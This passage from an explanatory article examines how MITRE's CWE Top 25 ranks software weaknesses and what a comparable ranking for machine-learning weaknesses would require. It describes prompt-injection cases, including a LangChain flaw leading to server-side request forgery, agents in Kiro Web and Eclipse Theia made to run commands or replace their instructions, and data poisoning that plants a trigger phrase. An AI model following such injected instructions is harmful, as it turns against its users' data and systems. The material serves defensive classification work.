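# Ranking the security weaknesses of machine-learning systems by frequency, impact and exploitability

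## How the CWE Top 25 ranks software weaknesses

Machine-learning systems have security weaknesses beyond those of the ordinary software around them. An outsider may be able to tamper with a model's training data, for example, or a language model may follow an instruction on a web page that its developer meant it only to read. Developers and security teams cannot work on everything at once, so they want to know which weaknesses are most common, most damaging and easiest to exploit. The CWE Top 25 is a well-known ranking of this kind for conventional software, and anyone who wants one for machine learning will probably start by looking at how it works.

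The Top 25 is an annual list of the types of mistake behind publicly reported software vulnerabilities. The MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit organisation, compiles it with the US cybersecurity agency CISA. According to MITRE's anniversary report, *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* (September 2026), experts first prioritised weaknesses by judgement, data were introduced later, and the current formula dates from 2019. The current edition is from 2025, and CISA's release notice, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), is dated 11 December. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) has entries up to 28 October 2026, none of which announces a 2026 edition.

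### From a mistake to a record

Suppose a company sells a program for running web shops, and the program's search box inserts whatever a customer types directly into a database command. A search for "garden chairs" returns garden chairs, but someone who types a fragment of SQL, the database's language, can alter the command and get the list of customers instead.

Letting typed text become part of a command is a *weakness*, a type of mistake that can cause trouble in any program that contains it. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's public catalogue of weaknesses, lists this one as CWE-89, SQL injection. The search box in version 4.1 of the shop program has a *vulnerability*, an exploitable instance of the weakness in one product. Typing the fragment is an *attack*. If a thief steals the customer list, the shop has had an *incident*.

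A researcher then finds the vulnerability and reports it. The vulnerability receives a *CVE record*, an entry in the public list of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures with an identifying number and a description. Only a CVE Numbering Authority, or *CNA*, may issue these records. The CNA is often the vendor, in this case the company that sells the shop program. The company then releases version 4.2, in which the search box treats typed text only as text.

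Someone also has to decide which weakness caused the vulnerability. MITRE's *2023 CWE Top 25 Methodology* calls this *root-cause mapping* and defines it as linking a vulnerability's description to the CWE entry or entries that best reflect its cause. The CNA may do this when it publishes the record. Otherwise, an analyst at the National Vulnerability Database (*NVD*) may do it later. The US standards agency NIST runs the NVD, which adds weakness types and severity scores to some CVE records.

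The severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (*CVSS*) and runs from 0 to 10. Its base score combines sub-scores for exploitability and impact. The exploitability sub-score depends on where an attacker can reach the vulnerability from, what conditions outside the attacker's control must hold, what privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and whether a victim has to take part. The impact sub-score measures the damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The shop's search box would score high because anyone on the internet can use it without an account, and a successful attack gives access to a database. In *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (2020), Galhardo, Mell and colleagues found that SQL-injection records from 2019 averaged 8.89.

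CISA can add the vulnerability to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog (*KEV*) if there is evidence that somebody has exploited it. CISA began the catalog in 2021 to help organisations decide what to patch first.

The CWE catalogue arranges its entries in a hierarchy, which also matters for the ranking. It listed 956 weaknesses as of October 2026, and since April it has had a separate view for those related to AI products. Very abstract "pillars" are at the top, followed by "classes", "bases" and finally "variants", which may apply to a single programming language or technology. SQL injection, for example, is a base, and its parent, the class CWE-74, covers all kinds of injection. MITRE wants CNAs to map vulnerabilities to bases and variants where possible, because developers can act on "SQL injection" but can do little about "improper access control".

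### How MITRE assembled the 2025 data

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* starts from 39,080 CVE records published between 1 June 2024 and 1 June 2025. MITRE gathered the weakness types that CNAs, NVD analysts and a CISA enrichment project had assigned to these records.

Many such mappings are poor. Some are too abstract to be useful, and others confuse the damage with the mistake that caused it. For example, when a record reports only that an attacker could read private data, someone may map it to CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information, although more than 300 different weaknesses can have that kind of effect, according to MITRE's *Supplemental Details* to the 2022 list. An automated scan therefore looked for records whose mapping was too abstract, belonged to a commonly misused type, or disagreed with a MITRE tool that predicts the weakness from keywords in the description. It flagged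 9,468 records, 24 percent of the total, from 281 CNAs.

For the first time, a language model then suggested more specific weaknesses for each doubtful record. It did so through a tool built by Chris Madden of Yahoo, which gave it the whole CWE catalogue and sets of accurate mappings. Reviewers did not always accept the suggestions, but MITRE thought the tool sometimes drew on technical details deep in a record's references that a human analyst would have missed for lack of time or expertise.

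On 19 August 2025, MITRE e-mailed each CNA its own batch of records with doubtful mappings, reasoning that a vendor knows its product better than any third party. In response, 170 CNAs had confirmed or corrected the mappings of 2,459 records by 17 November. They made up 60 percent of the CNAs, but their responses covered only 26 percent of the records.

MITRE's team worked through part of the remainder. The most prolific CNA, with 1,884 records in the batch, had often listed both a correct specific weakness and its abstract parent. Every mapping counts in the ranking, so each of these records had counted towards two weaknesses, and MITRE removed the parents. This noticeably reduced the abstract entries in the Top 25, which gives an idea of how much one organisation's habits can change the list. The team also reviewed 738 of 1,266 records that MITRE had issued as a "CNA of last resort", a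 role in which it covers vulnerabilities that no other CNA can or will handle, often with very little information.

The biggest change in 2025 was that MITRE stopped converting all mappings to View-1003, a reduced list of 130 weaknesses that NVD analysts use. In earlier years, it had moved each mapping to a weakness outside the list to that weakness's nearest ancestor on the list, or dropped the mapping if there was no such ancestor. The 2024 ranking covered 128 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *2024 “On the Cusp” Weaknesses Insights*, and the 2025 ranking covered 571, according to MITRE's *2025 “On the Cusp” Weaknesses Insights*.

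This changed the rankings. A heap-based buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory it reserved while running, was previously counted under its parent category, the out-of-bounds write. In 2025 it ranked 16th separately. Two other kinds of buffer overflow, also unranked the year before, came in 11th and 14th, and the out-of-bounds write fell from second to fifth. Improper privilege management dropped off the Top 25 with 219 records. It would have had 633 if MITRE had still counted its child weaknesses under it, which would probably have kept it on the list, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights*. These shifts don't necessarily reflect any change in how people write programs, because how common a weakness looks depends partly on how finely the catalogue divides it from its neighbours.

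### The danger score

MITRE ranks the weaknesses by what it calls a danger score, the product of a frequency term and a severity term. Write *N* for the number of records mapped to a weakness. The frequency term for weakness *X* places its count on a scale from the least to the most frequent weakness in the data:

$$Fr(X) = \frac{N_X - \min N}{\max N - \min N}$$

The severity term does the same with the average CVSS score of those records, on a scale from the lowest to the highest score of any record:

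$$Sv(X) = \frac{\text{average CVSS}_X - \min \text{CVSS}}{\max \text{CVSS} - \min \text{CVSS}}$$

The danger score is then

$$Score(X) = Fr(X) \times Sv(X) \times 100$$

The calculation includes only records with a CVSS version 3.0 or 3.1 score, because other versions use different scoring formulas.

An invented example with three weaknesses illustrates the terms. In it, the lowest CVSS score of any record is 2 and the highest is 10.

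| Invented weakness | Records | Average CVSS | Fr | Sv | Danger score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 |
| B | 240 | 8.8 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 17 |
| C | 50 | 9.6 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0 |

For B, the frequency term is (240 − 50) / (1,000 − 50) = 0.20 and the severity term is (8.8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.85, which gives a score of 17. C is the most severe of the three but scores zero, because the least frequent weakness always has a frequency term of zero.

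The real scores fall almost as steeply. The security vendor Agilicus reproduced them in a blog post, *Why we are still patching the same vulnerabilities*. Cross-site scripting, a weakness that lets an attacker's script run in another visitor's browser, leads with 60.38, followed by SQL injection with 28.72. The third entry has 13.64 and the 25th has 2.54. The most frequent weakness always has a frequency term of 1. If that weakness is again cross-site scripting, as it was in 2019, then 60.38 is its severity term times 100, and another weakness would need at least about 60 percent as many records to overtake it, even if every one of those records scored 10 for severity.

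### Exploitability and known exploitation

The formula has no separate term for exploitability. Ease of exploitation enters only through the CVSS base score, which combines it with impact before MITRE takes the average. A weakness whose vulnerabilities are easy to exploit but do modest harm can therefore have the same severity term as one whose vulnerabilities are hard to exploit but do severe harm. The formula also does not account for whether anyone has exploited a vulnerability. MITRE noted alongside its 2024 list that CVE reporting does not require this information.

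To fill the gap, MITRE publishes a companion list, *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026). It applies the same formula to the 182 records in the 2025 data, fewer than one in 200, that also appear in the KEV catalog.

| Weakness | Rank in KEV Top 10 | KEV records | Rank in Top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS command injection (CWE-78) | 1 | 20 | 9 |
| Use after free (CWE-416) | 2 | 14 | 7 |
| Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | 3 | 12 | 5 |
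| Missing authentication for critical function (CWE-306) | 4 | 11 | 21 |
| Deserialization of untrusted data (CWE-502) | 5 | 11 | 15 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Authentication bypass by an alternate path (CWE-288) | 8 | 6 | not in the list |
| Heap-based buffer overflow (CWE-122) | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 10 | 7 | 1 |

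Cross-site scripting drops from first place to tenth. Its count in the full data grew by more than 3,000 records in a single year, but the KEV catalog has only seven. OS command injection, which lets an attacker run commands on the machine itself, rises in the ranking. Severity also affects the order of the bottom rows. Cross-site scripting has one more record than either of the two weaknesses just above it, but ranks below them because its average CVSS score is lower. The counts run only as high as 20, so a difference in average CVSS is enough to change the order.

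MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* lists no KEV records for seven of its 25 entries. Cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a logged-in user into sending a valid request, ranks third, and missing authorization ranks fourth. The others are the classic buffer overflow (11th), NULL pointer dereference (13th), server-side request forgery (22nd), authorization bypass through a user-controlled key (24th) and allocation of resources without limits (25th).

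Attackers may be exploiting these seven weaknesses unnoticed, and CISA can list only exploitation that someone has noticed. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* explains why some kinds are hard to notice. In a request forgery, the malicious link may reach the victim outside the defender's network, and the application receives a well-formed request from an authorised user. An attack that exhausts a server's resources can be slow enough to look like ordinary load. The zero for the classic buffer overflow may partly reflect how vulnerabilities are labelled. MITRE suspects that CNAs overuse that entry because it is one of the few with "buffer overflow" in its name, and its close relatives, the stack-based and heap-based overflows, have ten KEV records between them.

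The sample is also small. MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* limits the list to ten because the weakness in 11th place had only four records, and from there down a single record more or less can change a rank. The higher ranks are more stable, but a gap of one or two records between neighbours is hardly evidence that attackers prefer one weakness to the other.

### The weight of frequency

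MITRE calculates a weakness's danger score by scaling its frequency and severity to values from 0 to 1 and multiplying them, so the formula treats the two equally. Galhardo and colleagues, most of them at NIST, tested whether the two also affect the ranking equally. They took the 17,308 CVE records from 2019, which NVD analysts had mapped to 124 weaknesses, and ranked those weaknesses by danger score, by frequency alone and by severity alone. They then compared the top of each ranking at every possible length.

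The danger list and the frequency list never differed by more than three weaknesses, and when both had 20 entries, they contained the same weaknesses. The danger list and the severity list differed by as many as 23, and only one of the ten most severe weaknesses was in the danger list's top 20. The danger score's correlation was 0.97 to 0.99 with frequency and 0.08 to 0.25 with severity, depending on how the researchers grouped the weaknesses.

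Frequency outweighs severity in the score because the two are distributed differently. A few weaknesses have a great many records and most have a handful, so nearly all of them fall just above zero on the 0-to-1 frequency scale. Average severities are spread much more evenly. When frequency varies a hundredfold and severity less than fourfold, their product follows frequency. Galhardo and colleagues also found a smaller fault in the severity term. It scales each weakness's average severity between the lowest and highest severities of single records, which the averages do not reach. In the 2019 data the term ranged only from 0.28 to 0.97, which further weakened the effect of severity.

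Their alternative takes the logarithm of the count twice, which flattens the steep curve of frequencies into something close to a straight line, and measures average severity against the lowest and highest *averages*:

$$F''(X) = \frac{\ln(\ln N_X)}{\ln(\ln \max N)}$$

$$S'(X) = \frac{\text{average CVSS}_X - \min(\text{average CVSS})}{\max(\text{average CVSS}) - \min(\text{average CVSS})}$$

$$MSSW(X) = F''(X) \times S'(X) \times 100$$

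MSSW stands for "most significant security weaknesses". A weakness with fewer than three records gets a frequency term of zero. The new formula reverses the order in the invented example above, with C scoring 71, B 68 and A zero. A's zero is an artefact, since some weakness has to have the lowest average, just as C had to have the lowest count before. Comparing B and C is more informative. B has almost five times as many records, but C is somewhat more severe and scores slightly higher.

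In the real 2019 data, the score's correlation with severity was at least 0.66, and its correlation with frequency was at least 0.81 in all variants but one. Cross-site scripting had the most records of any weakness (1,571) but an average severity of only 5.83. It ranked second in MITRE's list for that year but was absent from the researchers' top 20. SQL injection rose from sixth to first. Deserialization of untrusted data, a weakness in programs that rebuild objects from data an attacker may have prepared, rose from 23rd to second, with 83 records and an average severity of 9.01. The ranks in the two lists are not strictly comparable, because the researchers also ranked specific and abstract weaknesses separately and added each weakness's count to those of its parents.

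MITRE tested a version of the new formula on the 2022 data and found that the objection still held. Cross-site scripting ranked second that year, although its average CVSS score of 5.73 was the lowest among the entries in the Top 25 and those just below it. MITRE now acknowledges that its method is biased toward frequent weaknesses and gives much the same explanation for it. CVSS scores can differ by a factor of 100 at most, while the number of records per weakness ranged from 1 to 4,740.

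MITRE nevertheless kept the old formula in 2025. It says it counts frequency because a rarely discovered weakness should not rank high, however bad its consequences: "If developers are not making a particular mistake", there is no point in listing it. That principle is sensible for a list meant to tell developers which habits to drop, and it justifies a score near zero for a weakness with two or three records. It justifies the current frequency term less well, because developers were evidently making the mistake behind deserialization vulnerabilities, which had 83 records in a year. MITRE also holds that a low-impact weakness should stay off the list however common it is, but a ranking that hardly responds to severity cannot do much to keep such weaknesses off.

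The double logarithm can be criticized for giving frequency too little weight. In the invented example, a weakness with 1,000 records has a frequency term of 1 and a weakness with 50 records has a term of 0.71, so twenty times as many records raise the term by only about 40 percent. Galhardo and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the right balance and that deliberately favoring frequency or severity might serve some purposes better. Giving severity more weight also doesn't reliably bring a list closer to what attackers do. Cross-site request forgery ranked tenth among their specific weaknesses for 2019, but it is one of the seven with no KEV records in the 2025 data. This comparison is loose because the data are from different years and cross-site request forgery is hard to detect.

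### What has to hold for the count to work

Both formulas require a large set of records, each representing one vulnerability with one cause. MITRE can collect such a set because vulnerabilities in conventional software mostly share certain properties, and the method assumes each of these properties.

Counting flaws makes sense only if they are discrete. The search box in the shop program is one flaw, and a careless login page would be another. Even in ordinary software, what counts as one flaw is a little arbitrary. In MITRE's example, a web application has dozens of places open to cross-site scripting and a single weak authentication scheme that exposes everything, so cross-site scripting gets the higher count. More generally, counting gives more weight to implementation mistakes than to design errors, which tend to occur once per product. MITRE has suggested measuring the share of products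 with at least one vulnerability of a given type, but the Top 25 does not do so.

Each flaw also needs one identifiable root cause. When one weakness leads to another, MITRE has counted both as independent in past editions. At least 2,507 CVE records from 2020 and 2021 did not contain enough information to determine the weakness, which can leave nothing to count. For instance, a crash after an overlong input could come from a buffer overflow, excessive memory allocation or an unhandled error, each of which is a different CWE entry. Someone who can read the code can usually tell which one caused the crash.

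The vendor normally fills this role, and the method depends on someone doing so. The vendor, or another CNA responsible for the product, acknowledges the flaw, issues the record and answers MITRE's questions about the cause. The share of records with a weakness type from the publishing CNA rose from 53 percent in the 2024 edition to 67 percent in the 2025 edition, so MITRE relied more on these organisations in 2025. The records of the CNA of last resort suggest what the data look like when no such party exists.

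The method also assumes that a later version will fix the flaw. Each vulnerability counts once, when its record appears, and the formula leaves out how long it stays open and how many people use the product in the meantime. This simplification is tolerable as long as version 4.2 fixes what was wrong with version 4.1. If a flaw persisted through every later version, a single record would reflect very little of the danger.

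Finally, weaknesses have to be reported at least roughly in proportion to how often they occur. MITRE acknowledges several ways in which they are not. CVE records typically leave out vulnerabilities in online services, in software that an organisation writes for its own use, and in unreleased products. If a large contributor of records writes mainly in C, the typical mistakes of C programs look more common than they are. Fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program odd inputs until it crashes, finds many memory errors but misses much else, and human researchers have their specialities too. Nobody can tell from the records alone whether a weakness with few entries is rare in software or only hard to find.

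## What counts as a weakness in a machine-learning system

The CWE Top 25 counts records by type of weakness, so its ranking depends on the list of types. MITRE has been refining its list for conventional software for twenty years. Machine learning has several competing lists, most of which were created for purposes other than counting.

A ranking needs to sort vulnerabilities into classes by cause, because the cause is what a developer can fix. The classes should also be about equally abstract, and no vulnerability should fit into two of them. Otherwise ranks can change while the vulnerabilities stay the same.

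Suppose researchers collect 270 vulnerability records for machine-learning products and sort them into four classes. Every class has the same average CVSS score, so only the counts affect the ranking. The researchers later split the largest class by where the injected text comes from.

| Invented class | Records | Rank before the split | Rank after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 120 | 1 | – |
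| Prompt injection through text a user types | 48 | – | 3 |
| Prompt injection through web pages and documents | 42 | – | 4 |
| Prompt injection through replies from other programs | 30 | – | 5 |
| Unsafe loading of model files | 80 | 2 | 1 |
| Server-side request forgery | 50 | 3 | 2 |
| Missing authorization | 20 | 4 | 6 |

After the split, unsafe loading of model files ranks first and no kind of prompt injection ranks above third. Merging classes can instead raise their rank. If the researchers had left prompt injection whole and combined unsafe loading with request forgery as "trusting outside input", the new class would have had 130 records and ranked first. Overlap between classes also distorts the counts. If 30 of the 50 request forgeries began with a prompt injection and an analyst counted them in both classes, prompt injection would rise to 150 records with no new vulnerabilities.

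Galhardo and colleagues ranked abstract and specific weaknesses separately, so that broad classes weren't compared with narrow ones. Two classes at the same level can still overlap.

### MITRE's list of AI weaknesses

MITRE published View 1448, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, on 30 April 2026 with version 4.20 of the CWE catalogue. A view is a selection of catalogue entries for a particular audience. This one contains 17 weaknesses, all of which were already in the catalogue.

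Thirteen of them are general software weaknesses that often turn up in AI products, such as path traversal, missing authorization and cross-site scripting. Some have acquired new names in this setting. MITRE lists "excessive agency" as an alternative term for CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges. People in AI security use the term for an agent with more permissions than its task requires. MITRE also lists "pickling" as an alternative term for CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data, after the Python format many developers use to save trained models. Loading such a file can run code an attacker has hidden in it.

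The other four are specific to AI:

- **CWE-1039, inadequate handling of adversarial input perturbations.** A product recognises images, sounds or other complex inputs, and someone alters an input so that the product recognises the wrong thing. A few stickers on a stop sign might make a car's camera system read it as a speed limit. The weakness is that the product neither detects such alterations nor copes with them.
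- **CWE-1426, improper validation of generative AI output.** A product uses a generative model whose output it cannot directly control, and doesn't check that output against its security, content or privacy policy. An example is a coding assistant that runs whatever command the model writes. According to CVE Find's *Détail du CWE-1426* (2024), a copy of the entry, developers may overestimate protections such as input filters and model alignment (training a model to behave as intended).
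- **CWE-1427, improper neutralization of input used for LLM prompting.** A product builds a prompt from its developer's directions and text from outside, in such a way that the language model fails to distinguish between them. MITRE gives "prompt injection" as an alternative name.
- **CWE-1434, insecure setting of inference parameters.** A product runs a generative model with settings that produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs. One such setting is temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. A coding assistant with too high a temperature might recommend a software package that doesn't exist, and an attacker could publish malicious code under that name.

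CWE-1426 and CWE-1427 date from 2024. CWE-1434 followed in September 2025, in a release that the CWE Program's Artificial Intelligence Working Group helped to prepare (CWE Program, 2025).

The view is useful for browsing, but it would need revision before anyone could rank its entries, because they differ in how specific they are. CWE-1039 is a class, while the other three AI-specific entries are bases, which are one level more specific. The general group is more mixed, with three classes, nine bases and a variant. It includes both command injection and OS command injection, which is a type of command injection.

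CWE-1426, CWE-1427 and CWE-1434 also appear in both groups. MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML* describes the second group as weaknesses that "frequently appear in many kinds of software products that do not use AI/ML". A product with no language model is unlikely to have a weakness in how it prompts one, so the double listing looks like a mistake. The two groups have 20 entries in total, but only 17 are distinct.

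Two of the AI-specific entries are hard to count for other reasons. MITRE's *CWE-1426* discourages analysts from mapping vulnerabilities to that entry, but GCVE's *CWE-1426*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists three vulnerabilities mapped to it. MITRE allows mappings to CWE-1434 but knew of no clear example among CVE records when it added the entry. CVE Find's *CWE-1434 Detail* (2025) reproduces MITRE's explanation that reports may focus on the damage, and that a researcher without access to the source code and environment may never discover that a setting was the cause. The definition of CWE-1434 also depends on an "unacceptably high" rate of errors, so two analysts could disagree about whether a product has the weakness.

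Some well-known problems have no separate entry in the view. One is *data poisoning*, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data to change what the model learns. Another is *model extraction*, in which an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy. A third is *training-data leakage*, in which a model reveals private records it was trained on. MITRE advises analysts that "a high-level Pillar or class might still apply" to a weakness unique to AI. But MITRE tries to remove such abstract mappings from the Top 25 data, so a poisoning vulnerability would probably end up in a class too broad to be much use to a developer.

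### Attacks, weaknesses and harms

These gaps exist partly because people still struggle to tell the usual attacks on AI products apart from the weaknesses that make them possible, a difficulty MITRE acknowledges in a note to version 4.20. MITRE's AI working group has discussed the matter many times, but much of the recent research the group draws on is about attacks or about how AI systems are built.

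The usual terms make the difficulty worse. "Data poisoning", "model extraction" and "prompt injection" name things an attacker does, and "training-data leakage" names the damage. Identifying the weakness requires asking what about the product made the attack possible.

| Attack | Weakness behind it | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Altering an image | Small changes alter what the product recognises, and it does not detect them | A car misses a stop sign |
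| Data poisoning | The developer trains on data that outsiders can change, without checking it | The model misbehaves whenever a certain phrase appears |
| Model extraction | The service answers unlimited queries in great detail | A competitor gets a copy of the model |
| Extracting training data | The model has memorised private records and will repeat them | Strangers read someone's medical history |
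| Prompt injection | The model has no reliable way to separate instructions from data | An assistant forwards confidential e-mail |

The attacks and weaknesses in the table don't always correspond one to one, so a count of attacks can't be converted directly into a count of weaknesses. A service that answers unlimited queries makes extraction easier, but it also helps an attacker search for altered images that will fool it. Prompt injection may work because of several different weaknesses. The page *Prompt Injection*, from a personal project called Gurple that matches security frameworks to one another, links the attack to six CWE entries, including command injection, code injection, CWE-1426 and CWE-1427.

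The confusion between weaknesses and attacks is older than AI products. In a draft, MITRE (2007) discussed what to do with catalogue entries that described attacks. One option was to point readers to CAPEC, its separate catalogue of attack patterns, and to the associated weaknesses. MITRE has had less time to make such links for AI. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, the CWE-1427 page in MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of defensive techniques, lists no related attack or defence.

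### Whether AI needs its own classes

Some security specialists think AI systems don't need a separate security regime. Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring argued this in a 2023 CISA article, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, and Spring gave a talk at VulnCon 2026 titled *AI Systems Are Software Systems*. If they are right, the existing weakness catalogue and CVE records should be able to cover AI vulnerabilities, and vendors should have the same duties as before.

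MITRE cites both works in its AI view and supports them with the observation that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities ultimately result from weaknesses that appear in most kinds of software. The view's thirteen general entries outnumber the four specific to AI, but this is weak evidence for the same point because the view leaves out poisoning, extraction and leakage.

The opposing argument is that learned behaviour has no faulty line of code to name. A reviewer of the web shop's search box can point to the line that inserts typed text into a database command, but a language model's tendency to follow instructions on a web page comes from training and is spread across billions of numerical weights. The catalogue entry partly supports this argument. Inventive HQ's copy, *CWE-1427*, describes LLMs as "designed to treat all instructions as legitimate", which makes the problem sound like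 a property of the technology rather than a programmer's mistake.

MITRE reasonably answers that a weakness never had to be a line of code. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* says that weaknesses can also occur in a product's architecture or design. In its note on the AI view, MITRE adds that CWE mostly describes insecure *behaviour*, whether it comes from design, code, configuration or data. MITRE therefore considers the distinction between "control" and "data" less fundamental than many people in machine learning do. An analyst can report that a product follows instructions hidden in a customer's e-mail without knowing which weights are responsible, much as an analyst can report that a program lacks a password check without pointing to a line of code.

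This answer works for naming a weakness but is less convincing for counting vulnerabilities, because it can be unclear which product has the vulnerability. In late 2026, Amazon's cloud division AWS reported a vulnerability in Kiro Web, its hosted coding environment, and CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* reproduces the report. An outsider could prepare text that ran commands in the user's environment when the AI agent repeated it to the user. According to the record, this could happen with agents running "specific models", and five examples are named, including DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3-coder-next. Whether a user was at risk could therefore depend on the model as well as on Kiro's code.

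GCVE's *CWE 1427* includes MITRE's advice that developers should repeat their tests whenever they use a new model or update a model's weights. A CVE record normally identifies a product and its affected versions, which isn't enough if changing the model can introduce or remove the vulnerability. So Lai and Spring seem right about most of the catalogue, but the unit that the Top 25 counts would have to change.

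### What CWE 5.0 adds

Version 5.0 of the catalogue, released on 28 October 2026, makes such cases easier to describe. MITRE says it can now refer to phases of an AI product's lifecycle when it explains in an entry how a weakness arises and how to detect and reduce it. Collecting training data and fine-tuning a model don't clearly fit into the older phases, such as implementation and operation. If MITRE wrote an entry on data poisoning, it could now name the phase in which the untrusted data entered.

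Entries can also have *dimensions*, which identify what a weakness concerns, such as a behaviour, a resource or a type of technology. Dimensions can show how two entries are related as well, for example that a child entry differs from its parent only in covering a more specific resource. This could help someone choose classes of similar breadth for a ranking. CWE-1426 received dimensions in this release, but CWE-1427 did not.

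The third addition is a symmetric relation called "overlaps", for the uncommon case in which entries cover some of the same material. Marking an overlap would warn anyone counting records about possible duplicates, but it wouldn't determine which entry should get the count.

Version 5.0 also adds 16 weaknesses, but none of them is in the AI-specific group, whose membership is unchanged according to MITRE's change log. The log does show a change in the membership of the general group, so a new entry may have joined it or an existing one may have moved. The new weakness that MITRE describes at most length, CWE-1461, is about hardware designs that behave differently in simulation and in the finished circuit. CWE-1426, CWE-1427 and CWE-1434 appear to remain in both groups, since the log shows no change in their relations.

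### What the other taxonomies classify

Several other organisations have classified AI security problems, sometimes in more detail than CWE. Their classes could fill CWE's gaps, but many of them don't describe causes.

NIST's AI 100-2 taxonomy classifies attacks and the measures against them. MITRE ATLAS divides attacks into *tactics*, an attacker's aims at each stage, and *techniques*, the ways of achieving them. Prompt injection has an identifier in each. Both help defenders know what to expect, but how often a technique is used doesn't show which mistake a developer should stop making.

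AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, is closer to CWE in purpose. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) describes AVID's two ways of sorting problems: an "effect" view for auditors, which divides them into security, ethics and performance, and a "lifecycle" view for developers, which sorts them by six stages from business understanding to deployment. Many AVID entries describe problems that can occur without an attacker. In one report, a model that classifies text as positive or negative rated the neutral phrase "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. AVID filed the report under ethics.

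AVID's security branch mixes causes with attacks. Under "model bypass", for instance, it lists both insufficient training data, which is a cause, and adversarial examples, which an attacker uses. If someone fooled a classifier with an adversarial example because its developer had trained it on too little data, the record would fit both classes.

The security organisation OWASP lists risks. Its 2025 Top 10 for LLM applications includes an attack (prompt injection), a developer's mistake (improper output handling) and a harm (misinformation). OWASP ranks these entries, partly by expert vote. The mix is reasonable for a list meant to raise awareness, but one vulnerability may fit several entries.

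Two further taxonomies classify incidents. The CSET AI Harm Taxonomy requires a harmed party, a harmful event, an AI system and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The other, Goals, Methods, and Failures, is the only one of these taxonomies built around technical causes, such as a change over time in the data a system receives. Krawczyk and colleagues consider it well suited to short or incomplete reports. However, it covers failures of every kind, including many with causes that an attacker could not exploit.

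### One vulnerability in several classes

These differences matter for CVE-2023-32786, a vulnerability in LangChain, a framework developers use to connect language models to other programs. An attacker gives the application text containing an instruction to fetch a specific web address. The framework puts the text into a prompt, the model follows the instruction, and the server running the application requests the address.

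In *server-side request forgery* (CWE-918), an attacker makes a server send requests to a destination its operator did not intend. The server may be able to reach machines that the attacker cannot, such as a database inside a company's network. The application can also use what the server fetches in later steps, possibly with further instructions in it.

CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* (2024), a copy of MITRE's entry, lists the vulnerability as an example of a chain in which CWE-1427 leads to CWE-918. A ranking that counts only the first weakness in a chain would count the record under CWE-1427, while one that counts only the last would count it under CWE-918. The Top 25 counts every mapping, so it would count the record under both weaknesses if the record were mapped to both.

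One reason to choose CWE-918 is that a developer can prevent the request forgery by restricting the addresses the server may contact, even when the prompt injection succeeds. But prompt injection leads to different weaknesses in different products. In CVE-2024-5565, another of MITRE's examples, it let an attacker run Python code through a library that turns questions into database queries, so that chain ends in CWE-94, code injection. If every chain were counted only under its last weakness, prompt injection would largely disappear from the ranking and its records would be spread across older software weaknesses.

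A third candidate is CWE-1426, since LangChain acted on an address from the model without checking it. GCVE's *CWE-1426* lists a similar vulnerability in the chat program Mattermost, CVE-2025-31363, in which a prompt injection made the program's AI plugin contact servers it should not have been able to reach. Two similar vulnerabilities can therefore be counted under different weaknesses.

| Scheme | What its classes mainly name | Likely class for CVE-2023-32786 |
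|---|---|---|
| CWE, first link | Causes | CWE-1427 |
| CWE, last link | Causes | CWE-918 |
| CWE, every mapping | Causes | CWE-1427 and CWE-918 |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Attacks | Prompt injection |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques | LLM prompt injection |
| AVID | Effects | Security, perhaps as a software vulnerability |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications | Risks | Prompt injection |
| CSET AI Harm Taxonomy | Harms | None, unless somebody suffered harm |

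A record's classification also depends on when it was mapped. CWE-1427, which covers prompt injection, entered the catalogue in November 2024, so nobody who mapped the LangChain record in 2023 could have chosen it. If analysts don't revisit old records, prompt injection will seem to have begun in late 2024.

Even now, CWE-1427 isn't meant for every prompt injection. MITRE's guidance says that another weakness may be the root cause if the product took its prompt from an untrustworthy third party, or if the problem is a *jailbreak*, in which a user gets a model to ignore its restrictions. Vendors may list both weaknesses instead of choosing one. A record for the programming tool Eclipse Theia, in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, describes a malicious code repository whose files replaced the AI's instructions. It carries CWE-1427 and CWE-829, the inclusion of functionality from an untrusted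 source. The Kiro Web record carries CWE-1427 and CWE-78, OS command injection. Each record would count twice in a Top 25, once under each weakness.

### Requirements for a taxonomy that can be ranked

A taxonomy would need to meet roughly these conditions before anyone could use it to rank machine-learning weaknesses:

- Each class names a property of the product that someone could change, and leaves attacks and harms to separate fields.
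- Classes in the same ranking are about equally specific. Broader classes have a ranking of their own.
- A written rule decides which class gets the count when a vulnerability fits several or involves a chain.
- Data poisoning, model extraction and training-data leakage have classes for the weaknesses behind them.
- Analysts can recognise each class from the information that a vulnerability report usually contains.
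- Records identify the model and its version as well as the product.
- When a class is added, split or merged, analysts remap the older records before comparing years.

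## Case reports: who is responsible for a flaw and when it is fixed

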